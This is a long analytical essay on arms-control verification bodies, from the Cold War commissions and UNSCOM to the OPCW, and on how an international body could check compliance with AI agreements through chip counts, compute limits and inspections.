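In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their missile defences, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In December they created a commission to oversee these two agreements and an earlier one, from 1971, on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

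Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session. The following May, the Standing Consultative Commission (1973) adopted regulations that let the commissioners take turns presiding, raise any matter within their remit without advance notice, and write to each other between sessions. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, and each side paid its own costs.

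The commission was a standing review body, because its commissioners stayed in post and had a mandate to consider questions of compliance. But everyone who took part worked for one of the two governments. Each side relied on its own satellites for evidence and shared other information only if it chose to. The commission could not reach a conclusion that the accused state rejected, and it could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes.

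It was still useful when the two governments disagreed about what a rule meant. From 1973 the United States put temporary shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to keep off rain and snow during rebuilding. The Soviets objected to the shelters, which also hid the work from satellites. They dropped the complaint after the Americans halved the shelters' size, according to a press report from the time, *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*.

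Other disputes arose because the ABM Treaty restricted the testing of air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most early American complaints concerned ambiguities like this one, and the two countries settled them by negotiating agreed statements. In one such statement, the Standing Consultative Commission defined what counted as a test range and how the parties could use air-defence radars there.

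The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit every ambiguity in the next treaty, SALT II, but still called the Standing Consultative Commission a valuable forum for resolving such issues. Everard suggests in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that secrecy helped the commission to function, but observes that it left researchers with only glimpses of what the commissioners did. Most of the evidence for the commission's success therefore comes from the two governments that ran it, and outsiders have little with which to check the committee's judgement.

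### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed a country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could also track missiles passing overhead and guide interceptors towards them, which would help build the nationwide defence the treaty prohibited.

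The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the Siberian radar broke the ABM Treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The commission had no engineers of its own to examine the claim and no right to send anyone to the site, so the two sides repeated their positions for years.

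The commissioners could still agree on smaller things. In June 1985 they signed two "common understandings", one about the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported.

In 1987, the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors concluded that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would track satellites well. They also largely agreed that it could not run a missile defence. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet representatives in the commission eventually conceded the point about satellites.

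That did not get the radar dismantled. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* of August 1988, the U.S. government complained that it had been pressing the issue for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere, and warned that no new strategic arms agreement was possible while the radar stood. Meanwhile, the foreign ministers were bargaining directly over the radar. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* discusses letting the Soviets save some of their investment and issuing a joint statement on the treaty in return for dismantling the radar.

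In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to take the radar down. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that building it had been "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

Podvig and Woolf give the commission some credit because its discussions helped both sides understand exactly what the complaint was. That seems fair, but the Soviet government gave way because it wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the US Senate was unlikely to approve while the radar stood.

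Independent experts could probably have ended the argument about the radar's purpose much earlier. They would have been harder to dismiss than the American government, which had just announced a missile defence programme that the ABM Treaty did not allow and had an interest in showing that the Soviets were already cheating. The same experts would have had to examine the Soviet complaint about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think that complaint had some technical merit, but without a neutral examiner it produced no result.

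The commission's effectiveness also depended on the political climate. According to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration gave the commission a much smaller role between 1981 and 1985, and public accusations of cheating left it less room for discussion. Duffy and Loukiantzev likewise conclude that it resolved disputes productively except when relations were at their most hostile. This is a serious limitation, since governments most need someone to examine the facts when relations are hostile.

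### The later commissions and the end of New START

The two countries used the same model for each later treaty commission. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, START had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The START commissions decided by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues note, so an accused state could always block a ruling.

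Consensus can produce settlements that a stricter body would reject. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different so that inspectors could recognise it, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M. The commission made an exception and agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf think the RS-24 could have counted as a serious violation because it let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but the United States had decided not to pursue it.

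In the INF dispute, neither government was willing to compromise. The United States raised its suspicions with Russia in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not formally discuss the technical details until late 2016. American officials named the missile, the 9M729, only at the end of 2017, and never gave Russia the evidence that the versions it had tested from fixed and mobile launchers were the same. Russia denied the accusations and made its own. The treaty ended in August 2019.

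New START lasted longer. Before the Covid pandemic the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year under rules so detailed that they allowed inspectors "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues record that when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the commission had not met since October 2021. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

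The last of these commissions ended with New START. The earlier ones had ended when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and when START expired in 2009. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, called its commission "all-important", and the Council on Foreign Relations wants a similar body in any new agreement.

No agreement is in sight that a standing review body could be attached to. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the United States proposed multilateral talks after New START expired. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations.

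### Assembly, council and secretariat

Treaties with many members usually divide the work among three organs. All the members meet in an assembly, which approves the budget and elects a smaller council. The council meets throughout the year and makes most compliance decisions. A secretariat of paid staff collects the evidence.

The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its General Conference elects members to the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference must approve the choice. A council for AI might similarly reserve seats for the United States and China, which would be unlikely to accept a body that could meet without them.

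This arrangement makes the evidence somewhat independent of the parties to a dispute, but governments still decide what the evidence means. An accused state on the council has one vote and no veto, and it sits alongside countries with no direct stake in the dispute. Those countries may, however, trade their votes for concessions on unrelated issues.

The staff's independence has limits too. In April 2002 the United States persuaded OPCW members to dismiss the director general, José Bustani, whom they had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. The United States criticised his management, while Bustani attributed the dispute to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Forty-eight governments voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed with the support of fewer than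 half of the governments present. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then the OPCW had a new director general.

### Stopping an inspection and approving one

How a rule treats abstentions matters even more when a council votes on an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of 51 council members vote to approve it. Negotiators call the first a *red-light* rule and the second a *green-light* rule.

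Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75, so stopping a chemical inspection takes 31 votes. In general, if a council of *n* members needs *q* votes to act, the smallest group that can prevent action by withholding its votes is

n − q + 1

On the 41-member chemical council, 11 members can block a motion that needs 31 votes (41 − 31 + 1 = 11). On the 51-member test ban council, 22 members can block a motion that needs 30 votes (51 − 30 + 1 = 22).

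| | Chemical weapons council | Test ban council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 51 |
| What the council votes on | stopping the inspection | approving the inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 | 30 |
| Fewest members who can ensure that it goes ahead | 11 | 30 |
| Fewest members who can prevent it | 31 | 22 |

Suppose opinion divides in about the same way in both councils. In the chemical council, 16 members want the inspection, 17 oppose it and eight abstain. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead. In the test ban council, 20 members are in favour, 21 are against and ten abstain. Approval takes 30 votes, so there is no inspection. A government that abstains to avoid offending anyone therefore helps the accuser in the chemical council and the accused in the test ban council.

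The chemical weapons rule favours inspection even more strongly than the table suggests. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but blocking an inspection still requires three-quarters of the full council. If both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to block it.

The test ban rule was a compromise with governments, including China, that wanted inspections to require the council's approval. It protects states from harassment, but an accused state would still need a fairly broad coalition to block an inspection. The largest regional groups have ten seats each, so the 22 members it needs would have to come from at least three regions. A major power could probably assemble them. Neither rule has been used, because no state has requested a chemical challenge inspection and the test ban treaty has never entered into force.

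The IAEA's Board decides most questions, including findings of breach, by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. In September 2026 it sent Iran's case to the Security Council with 23 votes, which would not have been enough under a rule requiring three-quarters of all its members, or 27 votes.

### Checking compliance without exposing the state

Even a perfectly fair council may ask for more access than a state can safely give. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough of a state's military to prove that it is keeping its promises, but a rival could use the same information to attack it. An agreement is possible only if

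information needed to check compliance ≤ information the state can safely reveal

Missiles carried on trucks illustrate the problem. They would survive an attack because the enemy does not know where they are, but an inspector who visits each one to count it learns its location.

Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Sceptics can reply that a government with illegal weapons will also plead national security, and that outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Iraq's case helps separate them because investigators later established that it had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the early 1990s, yet it went on obstructing inspectors for years, when it had much less to hide. It also had grounds for fear. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections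 to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, and American and British aircraft had bombed some of those forces in December 1998.

Designers can change either side of the inequality. One way to make access safer is to control who receives the information. In a two-party commission, everything a state reveals goes straight to its rival, whereas a secretariat can keep the details and tell the members only its conclusion. The Iraqi case shows that this protection depends heavily on whether the staff really work for the organisation.

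Inspectors can also ask a narrower question. New START inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid the warheads' shape. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show inspectors only a green or a red light. They never put it into use, partly because hosts worry that such a device records more than it shows, and inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light.

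Inspectors can also look at a random sample. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and a government has hidden forbidden work in two of them. If inspectors choose six buildings at random, the chance that they miss both is

14/20 × 13/19 ≈ 0.48

The inspectors therefore have about a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one after seeing less than a third of the site. If they choose ten buildings, the chance rises to about 76 per cent. Even the smaller chance may deter a government that would lose a lot by being caught. But sampling works only if the host cannot move the evidence after learning which buildings the inspectors have picked.

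The evidence needed to verify an AI agreement is often itself sensitive, because a developer's code and data show both how it built a model and whether it followed the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices vetted by both sides could intercept the data passing between chips and check whether it matches the declared work, without giving inspectors the data itself. They caution that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

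## Whether a permanent body interferes in its members' affairs

A body that checks how states carry out an AI agreement has to examine companies, laboratories and decisions that each government would otherwise supervise alone. Many governments call this interference. International courts have rejected that complaint where the state had agreed to the obligation, but their reasoning gives much less support to a permanent body whose powers grow after a state has joined.

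### The objection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some matters are for each state alone to decide.
2. A permanent body that may question a government, enter sites on its territory and judge its conduct acts within those matters.
3. A state that consented to join did not consent to what the body later becomes.
4. Membership therefore costs a state part of its self-government.

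Suppose Country A joins an AI agreement in 2028 that lets a small office read its yearly declaration. By 2038 the same office sends inspectors to data centres and publishes the names of governments it considers in breach. Country A's parliament never voted for these new powers, and whenever its delegates objected, the other members outvoted them.

Without the premise about later consent, the argument would apply as much to a single visit by a temporary team as to a permanent body.

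### Matters for each state alone

The first premise has a basis in Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, under which nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The exception is enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the Security Council uses against threats to peace.

Article 2(7) restricts only powers that come from the Charter, so it would not stop states from signing a separate AI treaty that gave inspectors a right of entry. The article would matter more if the General Assembly set up the body by resolution, which is quicker than negotiating a treaty. The body's only source of power would then be the Charter, and its staff could enter a data centre only if the government let them in.

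What counts as domestic can also change. In November 1921 France issued decrees that automatically gave French nationality to many people born in its protectorates of Tunis and Morocco, including some British subjects. Britain protested, and France replied that nationality was its own affair. The League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, whether the dispute was solely domestic. The judges answered in February 1923 that this is "an essentially relative question" that depends on the development of international relations, according to the University of Melbourne's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*. Nationality was in principle for each state to decide, but both governments relied on treaties, and a dispute about treaties is international. The court did not decide which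 government had read the treaties correctly.

On this reasoning, a government that has promised to declare its large training runs cannot dismiss a question about its declaration as meddling. A critic might reply that the domestic sphere then protects very little, since one government can sign part of it away and bind its successors. That is a fair complaint about treaties that are hard to leave, but a state that signs nothing keeps its freedom. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. If the same is true of AI, neither the United States nor China currently has to let anyone check its training runs.

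A state harmed from abroad still has no general right to investigate on another state's territory without permission. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the British navy then swept the channel for evidence without Albania's permission. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions but condemned the sweep. It warned that such a right of intervention "would be reserved for the most powerful States", and repeated the passage in 1986. By the same logic, if a foreign AI agent breaks into a country's computers, that country can demand an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it cannot send its own investigators to the developer's offices.

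### Coercion

The 1986 judgment also bears on the second premise. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the contra rebels and mining its harbours, and the court ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour. It held that an intervention is unlawful only if it concerns a matter that a state may decide freely and involves coercion, which the judges called the essence of the wrong. Inspectors do not coerce a state if they arrive under an agreement and leave when the guards turn them away.

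The International Court of Justice also considered who may monitor a state's promises. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of breaking commitments it had made to the Organization of American States, including commitments on human rights. The court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself even on domestic policy, such as holding elections, but found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. It added that even if the pledge had been legally binding, only the organisation could have monitored it, not the United States. The organisation's human rights commission had already visited Nicaragua at the government's invitation and compiled two reports.

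A government that worries about interference has a reason to want an international body, because without one a powerful state is likely to do the judging. In this case, however, the law could not restrain the United States, which had stopped taking part before the court considered the merits and never accepted the judgment.

Pressure to join is harder to assess. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation might make a government feel it had no choice. The court would probably not have called that unlawful intervention. The United States had cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. The court did not consider these measures a breach of the non-intervention rule, though it found that some of them undermined a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. So a state's consent can be legally valid even when refusing would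 have been ruinous.

### Consent given in advance

On 21 March 1921 the British steamship *Wimbledon* reached the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, so it turned the ship away. It argued that it could not have renounced its neutrality in advance, because neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty.

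In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but declined to see that as giving up sovereignty, because the right to enter into such engagements "is an attribute of State sovereignty". The court also held that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly where its meaning is in doubt, though never against its plain terms. Schücking (1923), the German judge, dissented and cited the view that duties of this kind should limit a state's sovereignty as little as possible. Under either approach, an AI body would struggle to derive a right of inspection from a phrase as loose as "enable verification".

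The *Wimbledon* judgment is a good answer to a government that claims no treaty can bind it. The article *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* describes the court as getting around the tension between sovereignty and binding rules by treating treaty-making as part of sovereignty. However, the case is an odd example of free consent, since Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war.

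The canal clause was also fixed, so Germany could read in 1919 exactly what it would owe in 1921. A state that joins an organisation instead agrees to a procedure for making future decisions. Supporters of permanent bodies can reply that consent to the procedure covers the results, just as a candidate in an election accepts that someone else may win. That reply holds only while the body stays within the powers its members gave it. Members often disagree about where those powers end, which makes the third premise the strongest part of the objection.

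A permanent body does interfere in its members' affairs, in a limited sense. Each member gives up the freedom to do certain things in secret, but it also gains a way to find out whether other members are doing them. Every treaty restricts its members' freedom of action, so the restriction alone is not a reason to stay out.

### Four complaints

Governments that accuse a body of interference may mean any of four things. *Intrusion* means outsiders enter places or read records that a state would rather keep closed. *Spying* means someone uses an inspection to collect information for another purpose. *Growth of the mandate* means the body takes on tasks its members did not originally give it. *Unequal influence* means some members have much more control over the body than others, or escape rules that others must follow.

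Different kinds of interference need different remedies. Managed access, which lets a host cover its secrets during an inspection, reduces intrusion but does little about an organisation that one country dominates. Making the treaty harder to amend would slow the growth of the body's mandate but would not stop an inspector from also reporting to an intelligence agency.

### The UN commission in Iraq

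The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) involved all four complaints. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It was highly intrusive, but Iraq had a weak legal case against it. The council had acted under Chapter VII, so the exception in Article 2(7) applied, and Iraq had accepted the terms as a condition of the ceasefire.

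The inspectors in Iraq depended on intelligence from other governments. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that their success had always relied on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. By June 1992 they were running out of leads and had begun unannounced helicopter flights over suspected sites. A government with satellites and informants could therefore influence where the inspectors went, while most UN members had no such intelligence to offer.

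Iraq's obstruction then drew the inspectors into intelligence work of their own. TIME described a "slow slide into espionage", in which they turned from monitoring to spying to find what Iraq was hiding. By this account, the slide peaked in March 1998, when a trained operative of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as part of an inspection team. The commission expanded its methods because it could no longer do its original task without doing so, and this required no change to its mandate.

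American officials at first described any benefit to themselves as incidental. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported their position that the intelligence the United States received was a by-product of the inspectors' work. The officials denied that the eavesdropping was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Two months later, Gellman (1999) reported something more serious, citing US government employees and classified documents. For three years American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge. The White House did not deny gathering intelligence, but its spokesman maintained that everything the United States did was to support the commission, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

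Intelligence for inspections was hard to separate from intelligence for military use, because the security units that hid Iraq's weapons also protected its president. A recording of their radio traffic could help an inspector find a hidden document or an air force choose a target. But the secret channel Gellman described gave the commission nothing, so the needs of inspection cannot excuse it.

A UN panel reviewed the arrangement in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that the panel recommended employing UN staff wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. In December 1999 the council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. They carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003.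 Saddam Hussein still accused them of intelligence work, but no comparable evidence of infiltration emerged.

### Naming attackers at the OPCW

The 2018 dispute at the OPCW was mainly about the growth of its mandate. Until then, its investigators in Syria established whether someone had used chemical weapons but did not name those responsible. A separate team, which the Security Council had created in 2015, named them. That team closed after Russia vetoed proposals to renew it in late 2017.

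Britain and its allies then called a special session of all OPCW members. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This easily exceeded the required two-thirds of the votes cast, but the 82 governments in favour were fewer than half of the membership.

Russia argued that the members had rewritten the Chemical Weapons Convention without amending it, and had taken over a task that belonged to the Security Council. The argument has some force. A formal amendment fails if even one member votes against it, so the majority used an ordinary decision to do what it could never have done by amendment. The Convention's rules for investigating alleged attacks also focus on whether chemical weapons were used.

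The majority's reading seems defensible. The same rules require investigators to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, which comes close to identifying who used them. The Convention also empowers the members, meeting together, to promote its object and purpose, and naming an attacker imposes no penalty by itself. Still, few governments that joined in the 1990s could have predicted this reading.

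The dispute therefore supports the premise that initial consent may not cover what a body later becomes. It gives less support to the fear of gradual drift that Kratsios expressed about AI, because the staff did not extend their own powers. Governments extended them openly, by a recorded vote, after Russia had blocked the body that previously did this work. The wider powers also did not lead to more intrusion, because Syria kept the new team out and the investigators worked from samples, witnesses and other evidence gathered elsewhere. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

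The vote greatly weakened the organisation's habit of deciding by consensus, and Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election. But no state has left the Convention over the change. Members may value a treaty enough to tolerate a power they voted against, or they may think that leaving would look like an admission of guilt.

### The same inspection, once and every year

To see what permanence adds, suppose Country A admits four inspectors to a data centre for two days to count the chips and read the log of the jobs that ran on them. The inspectors could be a temporary team that the other members assembled in March and will dissolve in May, or staff of a permanent office that made the same visit last year and will make it again next year. In both cases, they have the same access to the site and its log during the visit.

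| Complaint | Temporary team | Permanent office |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | the same visit, and any later one needs a new agreement | the same visit, and later ones follow under the existing agreement |
| Spying | experts on loan go back to their own governments | career staff stay, but so does an archive worth stealing |
| Growth of the mandate | the team's work ends with its report | members can give the office new tasks, and its staff can ask for them |
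| Unequal influence | states that supply the experts and the leads have the most say | states that fund the office and fill its senior posts have the most say |

A single visit is no more intrusive when a permanent body conducts it, but a series of visits reveals more than the visits would separately. If inspectors count 100,000 chips in the first year, 150,000 in the second and 225,000 in the third, anyone with all three reports can see that the site grows by half each year and will probably hold about 340,000 in the fourth. That forecast would be very useful to a rival planning its own purchases. The body could reduce this risk by deleting the raw counts once it had confirmed each declaration, but it would then lose the long record that makes a permanent body better at noticing anything unusual.

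A permanent office is probably less likely than a temporary one to be used for spying. UNSCOM, which was meant to be temporary, suffered the most serious known infiltration of an inspectorate, partly because it had no career staff and had to borrow experts from governments. A borrowed expert depends on the government that lent him for his next promotion, while someone who expects to spend twenty years in an international office would put that career at risk by spying. Governments can still recruit career staff as agents, however.

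Regular visits also don't imply an accusation, unlike visits by a team that members assemble because of a suspicion. The growth of the mandate is therefore the only complaint that is clearly more serious for a permanent body. Members can limit that growth by listing all of the office's tasks and requiring a large majority to add one. These limits would hinder the office later, when developers find a way to train models that the list does not cover.

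### Treaties that promise not to intrude

Some recent agreements address this objection explicitly. Under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, governments report on their emissions and experts review the reports in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner" that respects national sovereignty. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, states that nothing in it lets the WHO's secretariat "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or require measures such as lockdowns, vaccination mandates or bans on travellers.

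The Paris clause has drawbacks. The expert reviewers may point out that a country has left a gas out of its figures, but they may not judge whether its target is adequate. A government with an unambitious target and perfect accounts therefore passes the review. A separate compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a required report, but it needs the country's consent to act on a submitted report that is seriously and persistently inconsistent with the rules. Fewer than half of the parties submitted their first report under the new rules by the deadline of 31 December 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states had discretion over timing.

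Governments chose the mild wording of the Paris Agreement's review clause partly because a harsher system had disappointed them. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Canada was heading for a large excess and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. The United States had never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement attracted almost every state, but it also let each government choose its own target, so its wide membership cannot be credited to the review clause alone.

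The WHO clause is a very small concession by comparison, because the negotiators were not planning to give the secretariat the power to order lockdowns. The more serious limit is that the WHO has no right to enter a country or demand its data. In June 2025 one of its expert groups reported that China had still not provided early genetic sequences and laboratory information that the WHO had requested for its investigation into the origin of Covid-19. The Pandemic Agreement did not create a right to obtain such information.

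An AI agreement could safely copy the WHO approach by stating that the body cannot write national AI laws or order a company to withdraw a model. Such a clause would not limit an office whose job is to check declarations. Including the word "non-intrusive" would do much more damage, because a state could cite it to refuse inspectors entry to a data centre.

Neither clause persuaded the United States, the government that complains most about global control. President Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement and the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he ended American participation in the pandemic negotiations. Italy abstained when WHO members voted on the pandemic agreement, and its health minister said it wanted to reaffirm national sovereignty over public health. The clauses may have reassured some of the 124 governments that voted in favour, but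 a government that distrusts an organisation is unlikely to trust its promise to restrain itself.

### What governments have said about AI

American officials have objected to international control of AI in increasingly general terms. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, took speeches like his as a sign that the new administration might move away from multilateral governance altogether. Kratsios confirmed this in September, telling the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, VOA reported, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation"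 of AI but conceded that "we have to watch it".

These statements are mostly about control, but the administration's conduct suggests a broader objection. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power to conduct inspections or impose obligations. The US government called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Promising that an AI body would only read voluntary reports might therefore not be enough to win American support.

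Yet Trump does not reject all verification. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was striking because a US refusal had ended talks on a biological inspection protocol in 2001. It suggests that the United States finds verification easier to accept when it leads the effort.

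The Chinese government talks much more warmly about the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, supports a central role for the UN and lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. Camp and Bachman identify the UN's role in overseeing AI as one of the main disagreements between the US and China. But China's statements do not offer to admit inspectors, and it could easily cite sovereignty as a reason to refuse them. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article from September 2026, argues that Beijing is content to hold "the high ground on governance rhetoric" while conceding nothing on capability.

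Nothing the United States and China have agreed on about AI so far involves outside checking. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has offered the other a way to verify that it keeps this promise.

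Britain's complaint was almost the opposite of Washington's. It declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025 because, its government said, the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

States without frontier developers have little for inspectors to inspect, so they worry less about intrusion than about unequal influence. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN that respects national sovereignty and gives developing countries access to the technology. According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way of freezing the gap in capabilities. India never joined the NPT, which froze a similar gap between its five nuclear powers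 and everyone else.

A computing limit could have a similar effect. Suppose an agreement barred any new developer from training runs above 10²⁶ operations but let companies that had already passed that level continue. Kenyan companies would lose nothing this year, but the rule would prevent them from catching up later. Requiring all developers, old and new, to report and test large models would avoid this, though it would still cost a small company more in proportion to its size. A body that certified national regulators instead of individual firms would intrude less, but it could disadvantage governments that cannot afford an expert regulator.

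These governments also have reason to worry about having no international body. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 gives other countries neither information nor a vote. The Tribune urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms between themselves. Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which would at least give them a place in the discussion. Few of the signatories have intelligence services that could find out what happens inside an American or Chinese data centre, so without an international body most would have to rely on what the developers' governments tell them.

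## What an international body could check about AI

Inspectors with access to a data centre could already learn a lot about its chips, but much less about the models trained on them. Several research groups believe a few years of engineering would close much of this gap, although much of the equipment is still untested.

### Commitments that leave evidence

Inspectors could not check a government's promise that its companies will train AI safely, because the promise does not specify what would count as a breach. The companies themselves may not know whether their training is safe. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), even developers find it hard to verify many properties of their own models directly.

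Drafters can make a promise checkable by writing it as a claim about something another state could observe. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls an agreement verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that another state could discover. Promises about intentions don't meet this standard, but a promise that no company will start an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁶ operations does, because such a run needs thousands of chips working for months, and the chips need a building and a great deal of electricity.

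| Claim | Evidence | What could remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| This site has no more than 100,000 chips | the chips, sales records, the power supply | what the chips did |
| No run exceeded 10²⁶ operations without a declaration | power use, data traffic between chips, job records | whether several small runs were parts of a large one |
| The company tested this model before release | the model file, test results | whether it released the same model, and whether the tests were any good |
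| The company will use the model only for peaceful purposes | none in advance | everything |

Items lower in the table leave less physical evidence, so most proposals concentrate on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a tracking system would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

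A rule can be checkable without reducing the danger it is meant to address. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could confirm that a company trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, someone would still have to show that staying below that number makes the model safer. Governments also have to decide which claims they want to check before engineers can finish the tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks governments for guidance on this because some tools work for only one kind of claim. Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from demand for them, but the request is reasonable.

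### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers sorted the ways of checking such claims into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). Other researchers have described tools of these kinds in more detail.

Oversight relies on people with access, such as auditors who read test results, inspectors who count chips, and employees who report what they see. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready for use because they need no new technology. But the value of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Where the state punishes informers, engineers may not report even a flagrant breach.

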